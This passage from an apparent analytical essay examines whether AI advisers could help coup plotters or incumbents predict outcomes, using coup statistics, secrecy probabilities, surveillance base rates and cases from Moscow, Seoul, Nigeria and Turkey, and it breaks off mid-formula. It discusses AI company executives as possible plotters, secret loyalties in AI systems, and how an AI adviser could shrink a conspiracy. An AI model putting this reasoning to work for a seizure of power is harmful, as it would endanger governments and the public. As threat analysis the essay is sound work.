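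Protests are one source of public news. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model a ruler who faces discontented citizens and an elite considering a coup. A large protest pools what many citizens know about the regime and gives every member of the elite the same signal, which each knows the others have seen. Elites therefore "overreact", giving the protest more weight than its information about the regime would justify. Casper and Tyson expected the effect to be stronger where the media are free, and their data on protests and coups support this. An analyst could therefore estimate public anger correctly from the size of a crowd and still underestimate the danger of a coup, because each general also takes into account that the others have seen the protest.

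### What past coups can teach an adviser

AI systems learn about politics largely from past cases, but coup attempts are an odd sample to learn from. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters move at the first moment when their prospects justify the risk of hanging. If success is worth b to them and failure costs k, an attempt is worthwhile once the chance of success reaches

k / (b + k)

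A coup becomes worth attempting at a one-half chance of success when success and failure matter equally, and at 75% when failure is three times as bad as success is good, as it was for the president in the earlier example. If plotters always launch as soon as they reach this point, the success rate of coups depends on how they weigh failure against success, and an analyst can't use it to learn about the regimes they attack. Plotters who face a stronger regime have to wait longer for a good enough chance, so they make fewer attempts, but about the same share succeed.

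The historical record fits this fairly well. Baker and colleagues count each year in which a country had at least one coup attempt, and find 839 between 1950 and 2021. A coup succeeded in 376 of them, or 45%. Attempts have become somewhat rarer in recent decades, while the success rate has stayed roughly stable. But a rate near one half could have other causes. A sharper test of Capozza's theory would be whether plotters with more to lose succeed more often.

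This selection can mislead an AI system that learns only from attempts. Suppose plotters act only in months when their chance of success reaches 50%, which happens in 100 of 1,000 months under a weak government but only 10 of 1,000 under a strong one. There will be 100 attempts against the weak government, with about 50 successes, and 10 against the strong one, with about 5. The system would find the same success rate in both countries and might conclude that a government's strength makes no difference. It might also estimate a 50% chance of success for a plot in one of the strong government's other 990 months, when the chance was too low for anyone to try.

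Baker and colleagues find that richer, faster-growing, more democratic and longer-lasting regimes face fewer coup attempts, but that the same factors do little to predict whether an attempt will succeed. They attribute this to having far fewer cases from which to estimate success, though the selection effect Capozza describes would also produce it. They also find that coup-proofing, meaning arrangements that rulers adopt to make coups harder, is associated with weaker regimes, and they suspect this is because rulers in danger are the ones who adopt it. An AI system that assumed coup-proofing caused the weakness would advise a government worried about a coup to drop its protections.

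Kuran argues that historians systematically overestimate what people could have known before a revolution, because its success exposes conflicts that had been hidden. A model trained on their accounts will find many warning signs before each revolution, but far fewer descriptions of the same signs in countries where no revolution followed.

Better information may also affect a coup's outcome less than one would expect. In one simulation, Baker and colleagues gave potential participants a more accurate picture of the regime's strength while keeping the number of attempts fixed. Successful coups rose only from 173 to about 173.4. Mainly, fewer people joined coups that were going to fail, and failures with wide support fell from three to about one. That drop involves very few cases, and the simulation concerns what participants know rather than what a single adviser knows.

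Misjudgment also affects who attempts a coup. If ten generals face the same poor odds, the one who badly overestimates the chances of success is the most likely to act. Overconfident plotters should therefore be overrepresented in failed coups. The two cases below are famous partly because they failed, so they can show how well-informed people misjudge their own troops, but not how often this happens.

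### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials formed an emergency committee and tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. One was the head of the KGB, which probably held better files on Soviet loyalties than anyone else. Rabinowitz notes that all the high-level officers supported the coup, which makes its failure hard to explain as a military defeat.

Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the Moscow building known as the White House. The committee planned for the army, the KGB and the Interior Ministry's troops to storm it together at one in the morning, then postponed the assault until three, but it never took place. According to a San José State University history, the army was waiting for the KGB to start, the KGB was waiting for the army, and the Interior Ministry's troops were waiting for both.

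According to Singh, as Orbach summarises him, Yeltsin's side used misinformation to convince the public and the army that the committee was a group of feeble old men and that soldiers were deserting it in large numbers. At the committee's televised press conference, its acting president's hands visibly shook. The members lost confidence, became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and cancelled the attack.

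Because the assault never began, nobody found out what most of the troops would have done. The committee counted on obedience at the start and expected refusal by the end, and it may have been wrong either time. An excellent analyst with the KGB's files could have noticed that the outcome depended on which force was willing to go first. But the files could hardly have shown which one that was, since each force was waiting to see what the others did.

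### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the order (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Martial law lasted about six hours.

Yoon maintains that he declared martial law only to warn a parliament that the opposition controlled. If so, he may never have relied on the troops to shut it down. The trial court rejected his account in February 2026 and sentenced him to life in prison. It found that he had sent the troops to paralyse parliament and arrest key politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). The Seoul High Court is due to rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027, according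 to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

Other rulings show that officials helped Yoon and that he took little advice. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The former defence minister and the former military counterintelligence chief were also sentenced to prison in the case. In July the Supreme Court had upheld a ruling that Yoon violated cabinet members' right to deliberate before he declared martial law. He called 11 of them to his office, and several later testified that he simply announced his decision. The courts found that he had told nine others too late or not at all.

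A better analyst could have foreseen part of the failure from public facts. The opposition controlled parliament, which could vote martial law down, so the order was unlikely to last if the members managed to meet. Whether they could meet depended on how far soldiers and police would go to stop elected politicians. Many of them may not have known that themselves until the politicians were in front of them. The failure of the blockade alone does not show whether they refused orders, carried them out slowly or received unclear orders.

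But an adviser did not need to know this to give Yoon good advice. Failure could mean a life sentence, and if failure is nine times as bad as success is good, acting makes sense only when the chance of success is above 90%. An honest adviser who could say only that the troops would probably obey should have told him not to try. Missing information about loyalties therefore makes it much harder to reassure a plotter than to warn one.

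### Advice that changes what it predicts

A forecast of loyalty can also go wrong because somebody acts on it. Suppose an adviser correctly tells a president that the ten commanders would obey an order today. Encouraged, the president brings troops closer to the capital and dismisses a colonel he has never liked. Some commanders conclude that he is strong, others that he is frightened, and each wonders what the rest think. The forecast was correct when the adviser made it, but the president's actions may have changed whether the commanders would obey.

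To avoid this, the adviser has to predict how the army will behave after the president has followed the advice. Sometimes more than one prediction would prove correct. The two commanders who want to be on the same side will obey if they both hear and believe a forecast that they will obey, and refuse if they both hear and believe a forecast that they will refuse. Since either forecast would be correct, the adviser would be choosing the outcome by picking one.

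The victorious radio announcements Singh describes work this way, and a widely trusted AI system might do the same without anyone intending it. If hundreds of officers asked the same system whether a coup would succeed, and each assumed the others were asking too, its answer could decide whether the coup succeeded. Even if a president keeps a forecast secret, the officers will still see what he does because of it.

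## What do plotters not know that incumbents do?

Plotters usually can't learn where someone stands without revealing something to that person. A president who wonders about a colonel's loyalty can ask the army chief, read the colonel's file or call him in to discuss his next posting. These are all routine, and the colonel learns little from them. A plotter who wants to know whether the colonel would join a coup eventually has to say something that a loyal officer would not say, and the colonel can repeat it to somebody else.

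### The price of a question

The earlier example of the commander gives a rough idea of what this costs. With success worth +1 and failure −3, an informant who was right 80% of the time was worth 0.24 to the president. Suppose a plotter has the same payoffs, but can get an equally good answer only by sounding out somebody who may report the conversation. If exposure is as bad as a failed coup and has probability p, asking is worth

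0.24 × (1 − p) − 3p

At p = 5%, the plotter gains about 0.08 from the answer, a third of what the president gained from it. When p is above about 7%, the gain is negative, and the plotter would do better to give up without asking.

One answer is rarely enough, because a coup needs many people. If each person approached reports the plot with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it is still secret after n approaches is

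(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, a plot has a 36% chance of staying secret through 20 approaches. If p is 2.5%, the chance is 60%. The chance falls below 50% at the 14th approach in the first case and at the 28th in the second.

Both percentages are only illustrations, and the formula wrongly treats the approaches as independent and equally risky. Plotters start with the people they trust most. Suppose the first ten approaches carry a risk of 1% each and the next ten a risk of 9%, so that the average is still 5%. The chance that the plot is still secret is 90% after the first ten approaches and 35% after all 20, which is almost the same as with a uniform 5% risk. Most of the danger therefore comes later, as the plot nears the size it needs to succeed.

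The plotter may also be wrong about everyone at once. Suppose the army is equally likely to be resentful, with a 1% risk of exposure per approach, or loyal, with a 9% risk. Secrecy then survives 20 approaches 82% of the time if the army is resentful and 15% of the time if it is loyal. The average is 48%, which is better than the 36% from a 5% risk per approach, but the plotter's actual chance is either 82% or 15%, and the plotter doesn't know which. A plotter who knew that all 20 people had kept quiet could be 84% sure that the army was resentful. Usually the plotter can't know this, because authorities who hear of a plot may say nothing while they find out who else is in it, and a plot under watch looks much the same to its members as one that is still secret.

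People also decide whether to report a plot partly by guessing what others will do. Someone who hears of a plot and stays silent risks punishment if it comes out another way. The charges in the Nigerian coup case described below include failure to disclose information, according to Mohammed (2026, *30 witnesses to testify against suspected Nigerian coup plotters (FULL LIST)*). As more people learn of a plot, it becomes more likely to come out, and each of them has a stronger reason to report it first, so p rises with n. Five sympathetic officers might all keep a plot secret if only they knew of it, but some of them would hurry to report it if 30 people knew.

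The risk also grows over time. If 20 people know of a plot and each has a 0.5% chance per month of giving it away, perhaps through a quarrel or a careless remark, the plot has about a 45% chance of leaking within six months, even if the leader approaches nobody new.

Plotters who take this risk still get unreliable answers. Someone who says yes may believe in the plot, be too frightened to refuse, or be an informer. Some security services have run fake conspiracies to see who would join, so an officer who raises the subject first may be working for the government.

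### What incumbents can see

Incumbents can learn many of the same things without incriminating themselves. Personnel files record postings, training grades, missed promotions and past investigations. With legal authority, security services can often obtain communications and bank records that show who has contacted or paid whom. Informants report on conversations that leave no record. Counterintelligence officers, whose job is to detect and mislead hostile spies and conspirators and to infiltrate their groups, can combine these sources.

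An incumbent's ability to compare sources may matter more than any single source. When two informants who don't know of each other describe a meeting the same way, both accounts become more credible. A plotter has trouble doing this, because checking one conspirator's word against another's means telling more people about the plot, and conspirators often know one another, so their accounts may not be independent.

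Incumbents can also arrest and question people, whereas a plotter can only ask and has to accept an evasive reply. An incumbent can hold suspects separately, so that none knows what the others have admitted, and use each answer to decide whom to question next. In Nigeria, the military arrested 15 more officers after interrogating the first 16, according to Vanguard's *Nigeria* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources. Frightened suspects name innocent people, and incumbents' files contain plenty of other errors, but an incumbent can keep collecting information, while every new inquiry puts a plotter in more danger.

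### Plots that never become attempts

This disadvantage should hurt plotters most early on, before any soldier has left barracks. Coup research provides little evidence about that stage. Singh's definition of an attempt requires an explicit action, and *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011), a widely used dataset, includes only illegal and overt attempts to unseat the executive. The rule is sensible, since historians can confirm that tanks surrounded a palace much more easily than they can confirm what six officers intended. Government accounts of plots are also unreliable, because a ruler may invent a plot to justify arresting rivals or deny a real one to seem secure.

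In *African Military Coups d'État, 1956–2001* (2003), Patrick McGowan counted 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in sub-Saharan Africa. For every four attempts, there were about three reported plots that never got that far. The true number of plots could be lower, because some governments probably made them up, or much higher, because plotters who give up have no reason to tell anyone.

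An adviser that learned only from attempts would be too optimistic about a plan still at the talking stage. In Baker and colleagues' data, 45% of coup attempts succeeded. Suppose 100 plots each require 20 approaches, each approach carries a 5% risk of exposure, and every plot that stays secret goes ahead. About 36 would be launched and 16 would succeed, so a plotter's chance of success at the outset would be about 16%, not the 45% the adviser would estimate from past attempts.

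### The alleged plot in Nigeria

In late September 2025, Nigeria's security forces arrested a group of army officers and others whom the government later accused of planning to overthrow President Bola Tinubu. A 16-part newspaper series gives an unusually detailed inside account of the alleged plot. According to its round-up, Premium Times' *Nigeria* (2026), the series draws on about 7,400 pages of investigation records, including suspects' statements, bank records and chat messages. What the defendants planned, said and paid remains an allegation, because investigators compiled the records for a prosecution, suspects made many of the statements in custody, and the defendants have pleaded not guilty.

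According to Premium Times, the plot began to unravel when an officer who knew about it contacted the army chief, Olufemi Oluyede, reportedly because he feared being treated as an accessory to treason if he kept quiet. At about the same time, the State Security Service (SSS), the domestic intelligence agency, gathered separate intelligence that serving officers were plotting, and its director briefed Oluyede in person. The two men then reportedly organised joint arrests. President Tinubu, whom the plotters allegedly planned to kill, travelled to another state on an official visit without knowing about any of this, and officials told him only after the first arrests.

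That account comes from unnamed officials, and another report differs. PRNigeria's *How DHQ Operatives Foiled Bloody Coup Plot Targeting Nigeria’s Top Leaders* (2025) credits Defence Headquarters, then under General Christopher Musa, with foiling the plot. In the Premium Times version, Musa heard about the operation only after it had begun. Agencies like to take credit for foiling a coup, so it's hard to be sure who noticed what first. If the story about the officer is right, it fits the point about silence, because he came forward out of fear that the plot would come out anyway.

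Investigators identified Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji as the main organiser. The army had twice passed him over for promotion to brigadier general. In his statement, he said the movement started by identifying officers who shared its concerns. If the other suspects' statements are true, several of the people he trusted were misleading him.

One was Ahmed Ibrahim, a police inspector who guarded the gates of the Presidential Villa, the president's compound in Abuja. According to Premium Times, Ibrahim gave the alleged plotters false hope and made money from them. In a video of his interview that prosecutors later played in court, Channels TV's *Alleged Coup Plot* reports, he admitted receiving between ₦1.4 million and ₦1.5 million, or roughly $1,000, and photographing the compound. He said he had only played along because he knew the plotters could never get in. A man on trial for treason has an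 obvious reason to say this, and the photographs weaken his claim. But if he was telling the truth, the plotters were paying a source inside the compound who believed their plan was impossible and had a financial reason not to tell them. He resembles the planted informant in the earlier example, who always said yes.

Erasmus Victor, a retired naval captain, told investigators a similar story. He said Ma'aji had asked him to approach wealthy sponsors and he had promised the colonel he would make enquiries, but he approached nobody and reported back that the sponsors had declined. Premium Times adds that Victor suspected the plot was a scam, because a rich man who lost money to a fake coup could hardly go to the police. Ma'aji could hardly have gone to the police either if someone had cheated him. Unlike ordinary business partners, plotters cannot safely check a reference or sue.

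Victor's statement also shows why one figure for p is too simple. He said he knew of the plot and didn't report it because of his friendship with Ma'aji. The friendship may have kept him quiet, but by his account it didn't lead him to give any real help. An outsider could have counted Victor as a supporter because he hadn't gone to the authorities, and the colonel may have made the same mistake.

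Others also told interrogators about their doubts. One officer questioned Ma'aji's character and judgement, and another participant came to regard him as a "joker" who failed to deliver the logistics. Suspects in custody gain by distancing themselves from an alleged ringleader, so these opinions may have hardened after the arrests. The plotters may have been just as mistaken about whom they could safely approach. allAfrica reports that Zekeri Umoru, another defendant and an electrician at the Villa, said the people they planned to recruit there included SSS officials. Those officials would have been colleagues of the people collecting intelligence on the plot.

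Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* (2026) reports Ma'aji's account of his own arrest. On 29 September, he said, Oluyede phoned and told him to hurry to a meeting about his promotion. He drove there "with very high morale". Oluyede asked about his service record and course grades and assured him that he would be promoted that year. The chief of defence intelligence then arrived and told him to collect a message for a retired general. Oluyede gave Ma'aji $1,000 for his welfare and told him to go along. Ma'aji followed the intelligence chief by car to the Defence Intelligence Agency. By the time an officer there began asking about the plot, one of his alleged partners was already in custody.

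The authorities needed no secret source to choose this bait. The army had itself refused Ma'aji the promotion, so it knew what he wanted. He didn't know what the army had learned about him. (Ma'aji's account also conflicts with Premium Times' earlier report, which dated the joint operation to 30 September and had the defence intelligence chief learning of it after the arrests.)

The same files suggest that incumbents can also miss a plot. In 2023 the Defence Intelligence Agency held Ma'aji overnight on suspicion that politicians were using him to disrupt that year's elections. By his account, it took his phone for forensic screening, found no evidence and released him with a verbal apology. He says the suspicion was false, but also that he started rallying officers for a coup that year. If he had started before he was detained, the agency missed the plot while it was holding him and his phone.

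People outside the security services knew much less. In October 2025, Defence Headquarters described the arrests as a matter of discipline and linked the officers' grievances to failed promotion exams. It acknowledged a coup plot only on 26 January 2026. An adviser relying on official statements before then would have learned, correctly, that some officers were unhappy about their careers, but would not have learned of the plot. The plotters' motives are still in dispute. Musa, now defence minister, said in September 2026 that they had acted "for money alone", as Premium Times reported. Ma'aji wrote that they had acted out of patriotism.

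The cases are before two courts. At the Federal High Court in Abuja, six defendants, including Ibrahim, Victor and Umoru, pleaded not guilty in April 2026 to 13 charges, including treason and terrorism. Reuters' *Six suspected Nigerian coup plotters plead not guilty as court adjourns trial* (2026) adds that a seventh suspect, a former state governor, was still at large. He is Timipre Sylva, whom investigators accuse of financing the plot and who denies any involvement. The defendants argued that investigators had coerced their statements. On 5 November the judge rejected this claim as an afterthought and admitted both the written statements and the recordings, according to Ayobami's *Court admits FG's evidence against six alleged coup plotters* (2026). The ruling does not establish that the statements are true or that the defendants are guilty. Ma'aji is among 36 serving personnel before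 a separate court martial. NigerianEye's *Alleged Coup Trial* (2026) reported that the court martial had postponed until 5 October its own ruling on whether to admit the suspects' statements.

### The tip-off in Turkey

In the Nigerian case, the authorities apparently hid what they knew until the arrests. Turkey's response to a tip-off in 2016 was easier for plotters to notice. On the afternoon of 15 July, an army major went to the national intelligence agency and reported a plan to seize its chief that night. The agency alerted the military leadership, which banned military flights and ordered tanks to stay in their bases.

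According to Turkish prosecutors, the plotters had planned to start at three in the morning, when most of the country would have been asleep. They brought the operation forward to the evening of the 15th once they realised that something had leaked. Soldiers therefore blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul while people were still out or watching television, and people were still awake when President Erdoğan appeared on a phone screen after midnight and called them into the streets.

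The tip-off didn't stop the coup attempt, and the government still lacked a full account of it. The major reported only part of the plan, and Erdoğan later said he first heard of the trouble from his brother-in-law. But the leak forced the plotters to choose quickly between abandoning the plan and launching it at the wrong hour, without time to find out which units were ready. The plotters also learned from the flight ban that somebody had talked. Incumbents therefore face a smaller version of the plotters' problem, since acting openly on a secret report can reveal that they have it.

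### Four kinds of plotter

The handicap depends a good deal on who is plotting, because an exiled politician and a sitting president start with very different information, even if they want the same office.

| Plotter | Can normally see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | News, published laws, public careers | Security files, the mood in barracks, what the state already knows |
| Serving officer | Own unit, colleagues' complaints, some orders | Other services, the contents of his own security file |
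| Head of state | Intelligence briefings, appointments, troop positions | Whether people would obey an unlawful order |
| AI company executive | Own staff and systems, some records of how customers use them | Soldiers' dispositions, secret inquiries into the company |

Outsiders are the plotters worst placed to gather information. A stranger who asks about a regiment's mood attracts attention, so even a harmless question carries some risk. A serving officer can discuss pay and promotions without standing out, because everyone else does, and may have known some colleagues for 20 years. But he knows much less about people outside his own branch. He is also more exposed to the incumbent than an exile is, because his superiors can transfer him, search his office or summon him to a meeting.

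A head of state attempting a self-coup begins with most of the incumbent's advantages. Presidents can ask, without arousing suspicion, how many troops are near the capital and which generals deserve promotion. They can also legally replace a judge or a police chief and watch who objects. The p in the secrecy formula is close to zero for such questions. It rises sharply when a president needs to know whether a commander would obey an unlawful order, because there is hardly an innocent way to ask. A president who consults as few people as Yoon did reduces the risk of a leak but is also less likely to hear that the plan will fail. Presidents also see only what their agencies pass on, and Tinubu's agencies had not told him of an alleged plan to kill him.

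A newer kind of plotter is the executive of an AI company, who may see what staff are working on and how the company's systems behave. The company may also hold conversations in which officials or soldiers have described their worries, although privacy law and contracts generally forbid searching them for political purposes. But the executive knows little more about the army than any other outsider, and so would struggle to predict whether soldiers would change sides, or just stay in barracks, if the plan required it.

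Secret loyalties, the second route to a coup that Forethought describes, would change the calculation because the plan would depend on fewer people. If each person who knew of it had a 5% chance of exposing it, a plan known to three engineers would stay secret 86% of the time, compared with 36% for one known to 20 officers. Engineers might be more likely than officers to report a plan, and a company can make secrecy harder by having several teams inspect the same system. But the comparison helps to explain why Forethought worries about people who control AI systems, even though those people know so little about what happens in barracks.

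### What an AI adviser would change

An AI adviser would help the outsider most with public information. It could read every published law, speech and promotion list, which once took a staff of researchers. The serving officer would learn more about the other services, but only what is on the public record. A head of state already has analysts and would gain less, though the adviser might answer more bluntly than officials who fear for their jobs.

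An AI adviser might also reduce the number of people who have to know about the plot. If it did the drafting and planning that would otherwise require eight human conspirators, a plot that needed 20 approaches would need only 12. If each approach carried a 5% risk of exposure, the chance of secrecy would rise from 36% to 54%. This gain comes from replacing people rather than from understanding them better, and an adviser can't replace the officers who command the troops, whose answers the plotter most needs and has most reason to fear.

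A plotter who consults an AI system instead of a human strategist may still reveal the plot. If another company runs the system, that company may keep records, look for misuse and answer to courts. Executives who control the system themselves, and heads of state with exclusive access to one, would be less exposed, so the benefit of confidential advice goes mostly to people who are already powerful.

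A good adviser could also have spotted some of the weaknesses in the alleged Nigerian plot. It could have pointed out that the guard was making money by sounding hopeful and that Victor's sponsors always declined. Noticing these things takes only ordinary scepticism, and each is a reason to stop.

No adviser could have told Colonel Ma'aji whether someone had already revealed the plot. An AI adviser might have found it odd that the army chief would call him personally about a promotion he had missed twice. But the call would have been the same whether the offer was real or a trap, and Ma'aji could hardly have asked anyone at headquarters which it was.

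## How well do incumbents with surveillance data know where they stand?

Incumbents have surveillance files that plotters lack, but much of what they contain comes from people who knew the state might be listening. More surveillance brings in more data but can make each piece less informative.

### The dictator's dilemma

A dictator can command worship but can't tell whether anyone means it. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, illustrates this with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him their prizes for it, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly. Nero decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler learns from what they say, and so the more reason the ruler has to feel insecure.

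In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu gave a speech from a balcony in Bucharest condemning unrest in another city. Party officials had gathered the crowd, and he seems to have expected cheers, but people jeered. He and his wife were executed four days later. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, treat him as a victim of Wintrobe's dilemma, in which repression makes people hide their views from the ruler. But they also point out that a ruler who already has a large security force can put down a challenge more easily, so repression may leave a ruler less informed but safer.

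In their model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither the ruler nor the opposition can observe which. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular one receives it with probability q, which rises with repression. If p is the chance that the ruler is popular before anyone sees the crowds, the chance after seeing them cheer is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and crowds always cheer popular rulers. If crowds also cheer 10% of unpopular rulers, cheering raises the chance that this ruler is popular to 87%. If they cheer half of unpopular rulers, the chance rises to 57%, and if they cheer 90%, it rises to only 43%.

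The ruler must then choose between mobilising the security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, and waiting, which may be fatal. The opposition sees the same crowds and has the same doubts. Suppose it challenges the ruler whenever it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the ruler is unpopular. In the mildest of the three regimes, it believes the cheering and does not act, so the ruler has no dilemma. In the other two, it challenges the ruler.

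Information would clearly help the ruler of the middle regime. Suppose staying in power is worth 1 and mobilising subtracts 0.5. Waiting is then worth 0.57, slightly more than the 0.5 from mobilising. A secret and perfectly reliable source would raise this to 0.79, because the ruler would mobilise only when unpopular. A partly rigged election would raise it further, to 0.82. The ruler allows enough real competition for a victory to be evidence of popularity, for instance by letting some opponents stand or admitting observers to some cities. A popular ruler then always wins, and an unpopular one wins as often as possible while opponents still find the result convincing (57% of the time here).

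The election does better because it changes what the opposition believes. A private analysis from an AI adviser can't do that, and opponents would hardly trust it if the ruler published it. However, a ruler who could mobilise for less than about 0.43 would prefer the secret source. Still, Gehlbach and colleagues show that part of an incumbent's problem would remain even with perfect surveillance.

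### Learning from what frightened people say

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that twentieth-century dictatorships collected more information in one place than they could use, and that AI might turn this weakness into a strength by making use of it. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued instead that AI could weaken autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

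They argue that officials whose careers depend on the figures they report will adjust those figures. A system trained on the figures learns the adjustments along with the facts. Its output then guides policy, which produces more data of the same kind. Suppose a security service distrusts officers from one province and investigates them ten times as often as the rest. If investigators find something wrong with one officer in 20 wherever they look, the province will produce ten times as many cases per head. A system trained on those cases will rate the province's officers as more dangerous, and the service will investigate them even more. In a democracy a journalist or a court might notice the error, but in a dictatorship the people who notice it have good reason to keep quiet.

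In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later described these as claims about what was plausible, which nobody should stake their life on. He thought Eddie Yang, then a political science doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, had better evidence for a similar view, which Yang had reached independently.

Yang collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. He tested how well AI could learn to censor from such data. Its accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased, according to the paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reprints. The drop was larger in a crisis, when people say things they had kept to themselves, using language that was rare in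 the AI's training data. Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

Adding more Weibo posts hardly improved the system, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, improved it significantly. This fits the theory of garbling, since more posts written in fear could not restore what people had left out, while freer posts could supply some of it.

Yang's experiment tested whether a machine could recognise sensitive posts, which is a different task from judging whether a general is loyal. It also predates today's language models, which were trained on a great deal of uncensored text and so may be able to recognise how angry people write. But the remedy Yang found is much harder to apply to elites, because no uncensored network exists on which serving generals discuss their president. Exiles and defectors speak more freely, but because they left, an adviser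 may learn little from their views about those who stayed.

An AI adviser may also learn a regime's view of itself from its training data. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, had over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia. When he asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, its answer in Chinese praised Mao more than its answer in English. A ruler who asked such a system about public opinion could get the government's own propaganda back from what looks like an independent source.

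### Searching a million people for a hundred enemies

Even with honest data, an incumbent whose system scores people for risk has to decide what score counts as suspicious. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, April 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A lower cut-off misses fewer real opponents but catches more harmless people, who may become angry. Better technology can reduce both errors, but as long as the system makes any, somebody has to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

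The choice is hardest when real threats are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat and a system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else. A scan of a million people will catch 99 of the 100 threats, but it will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people, so only about one flag in 100 is right. If only ten of the million were threats, as in another of the paper's examples, about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

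In general, if b is the base rate (how common threats are), t the share of threats that the system flags, and f the share of harmless people it flags, then the chance that a flagged person is a threat is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, even a small f makes the second term in the denominator much larger than the first. This does not show up in the overall accuracy figure, because a system that never flagged anyone would still be right about 99.99% of the population.

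An incumbent can reduce false alarms by testing the flagged people a second time. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only of a single test. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real threats and clear all but about 100 of the innocent people. About half of the people still flagged would then be real threats. A test with independent errors is hard to find, however. A second model reading the same messages will probably misclassify the same jokes, and sending investigators to 10,098 homes takes time and attracts attention.

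Anastasopoulos and Lian's main historical example is China's response to covid. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine people to their homes. The system sometimes quarantined healthy people without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. After protests in several cities in November 2022, the government lifted many restrictions while detaining some protesters. The researchers call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

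The episode supports the argument only in part, and the arithmetic is stronger support. The app was meant to detect infection risk, and people had many reasons besides its errors to be tired of lockdowns. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. A perfectly accurate system would not have prevented that deliberate abuse.

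### Three disloyal officers among 300

Coups usually depend on a much smaller group than the whole population. Suppose a president worries about 300 senior officers, three of whom would join a plot. The base rate is one in 100, a hundred times higher than in the population example, so false alarms are much less of a problem.

| Group scanned | Real threats | Accuracy | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
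|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 residents | 100 | 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 300 officers | 3 | 99% | about 3 | about 3 | 50% |
| 300 officers | 3 | 90% | about 3 | about 30 | 8% |

At 99% accuracy, the president has about six names, and half of them are right. Even 33 names are few enough for a security service to investigate one by one, using sources that the first test did not. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much more useful when a state already has a suspect than when it is searching through millions of strangers. Senior officers fall between these two cases, because the state may have no particular reason to suspect any of them but has a thick file on each.

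Monitoring a small elite mostly avoids the flood of false alarms that is the best-known objection to mass surveillance. But each mistake matters more. A state can miss one dissident in 100 and hardly notice, but missing one of three disloyal generals may bring down a president. At 90% accuracy, the chance of catching all three is only 73%.

False accusations also do more harm. A president who dismissed everyone the 90% system flagged would lose about a tenth of the senior officers, nearly all of them loyal. If one in ten of those 30 officers then turned against the president, the purge would create about as many enemies as it removed. Investigating the flagged officers quietly would do less damage, but senior officers have friends in the security services and often find out.

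The president also has no good way to learn how accurate the system is. A system that catches only half of all disloyal officers would still catch all three one time in eight, and would then look perfect. Usually the president can't count the successes, because nobody knows which officers were disloyal until some of them act. If the president dismisses an officer before he acts, nobody learns whether the system was right about him. Accuracy figures of 90% or 99% for an AI loyalty test would therefore be very hard to verify in a group this small. With a million residents, an incumbent can at least compare predictions with thousands of later events.

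People who know they are being watched change their behaviour, and this applies to elites at least as strongly as to the public. Officials understand surveillance better than most citizens do, and some of them run it. The head of the KGB, who should have warned Gorbachev about the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, was one of the plotters.

The number of disloyal officers isn't fixed. Three officers out of 300 may be willing to start a coup, while 150 more would join one that seemed to be winning. A system that correctly identified the three could still leave a president badly mistaken about how safe the government was.

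### Why subordinates send good news

Rulers usually read summaries of surveillance data rather than the data itself, and the people who write those summaries have jobs, and sometimes lives, that depend on how the ruler takes the news. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) ask why rulers with ministries of experts make disastrous decisions that those experts could have warned them against. They present a model of how this problem can get worse over time, which they call degenerate autocracy.

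In the model, a ruler can take a costly precaution or carry on as normal, and falls only after carrying on when the regime was vulnerable. The ruler relies on a lieutenant to say whether the danger is real. The lieutenant's competence, θ, is the chance of reading the situation correctly. A lieutenant who detects danger can report it and collect a wage, w, or can falsely reassure the ruler and hope to be rewarded by the opposition. If the ruler falls, the reward is R. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the ruler survives and imposes a punishment, π. With q as the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, lying pays when

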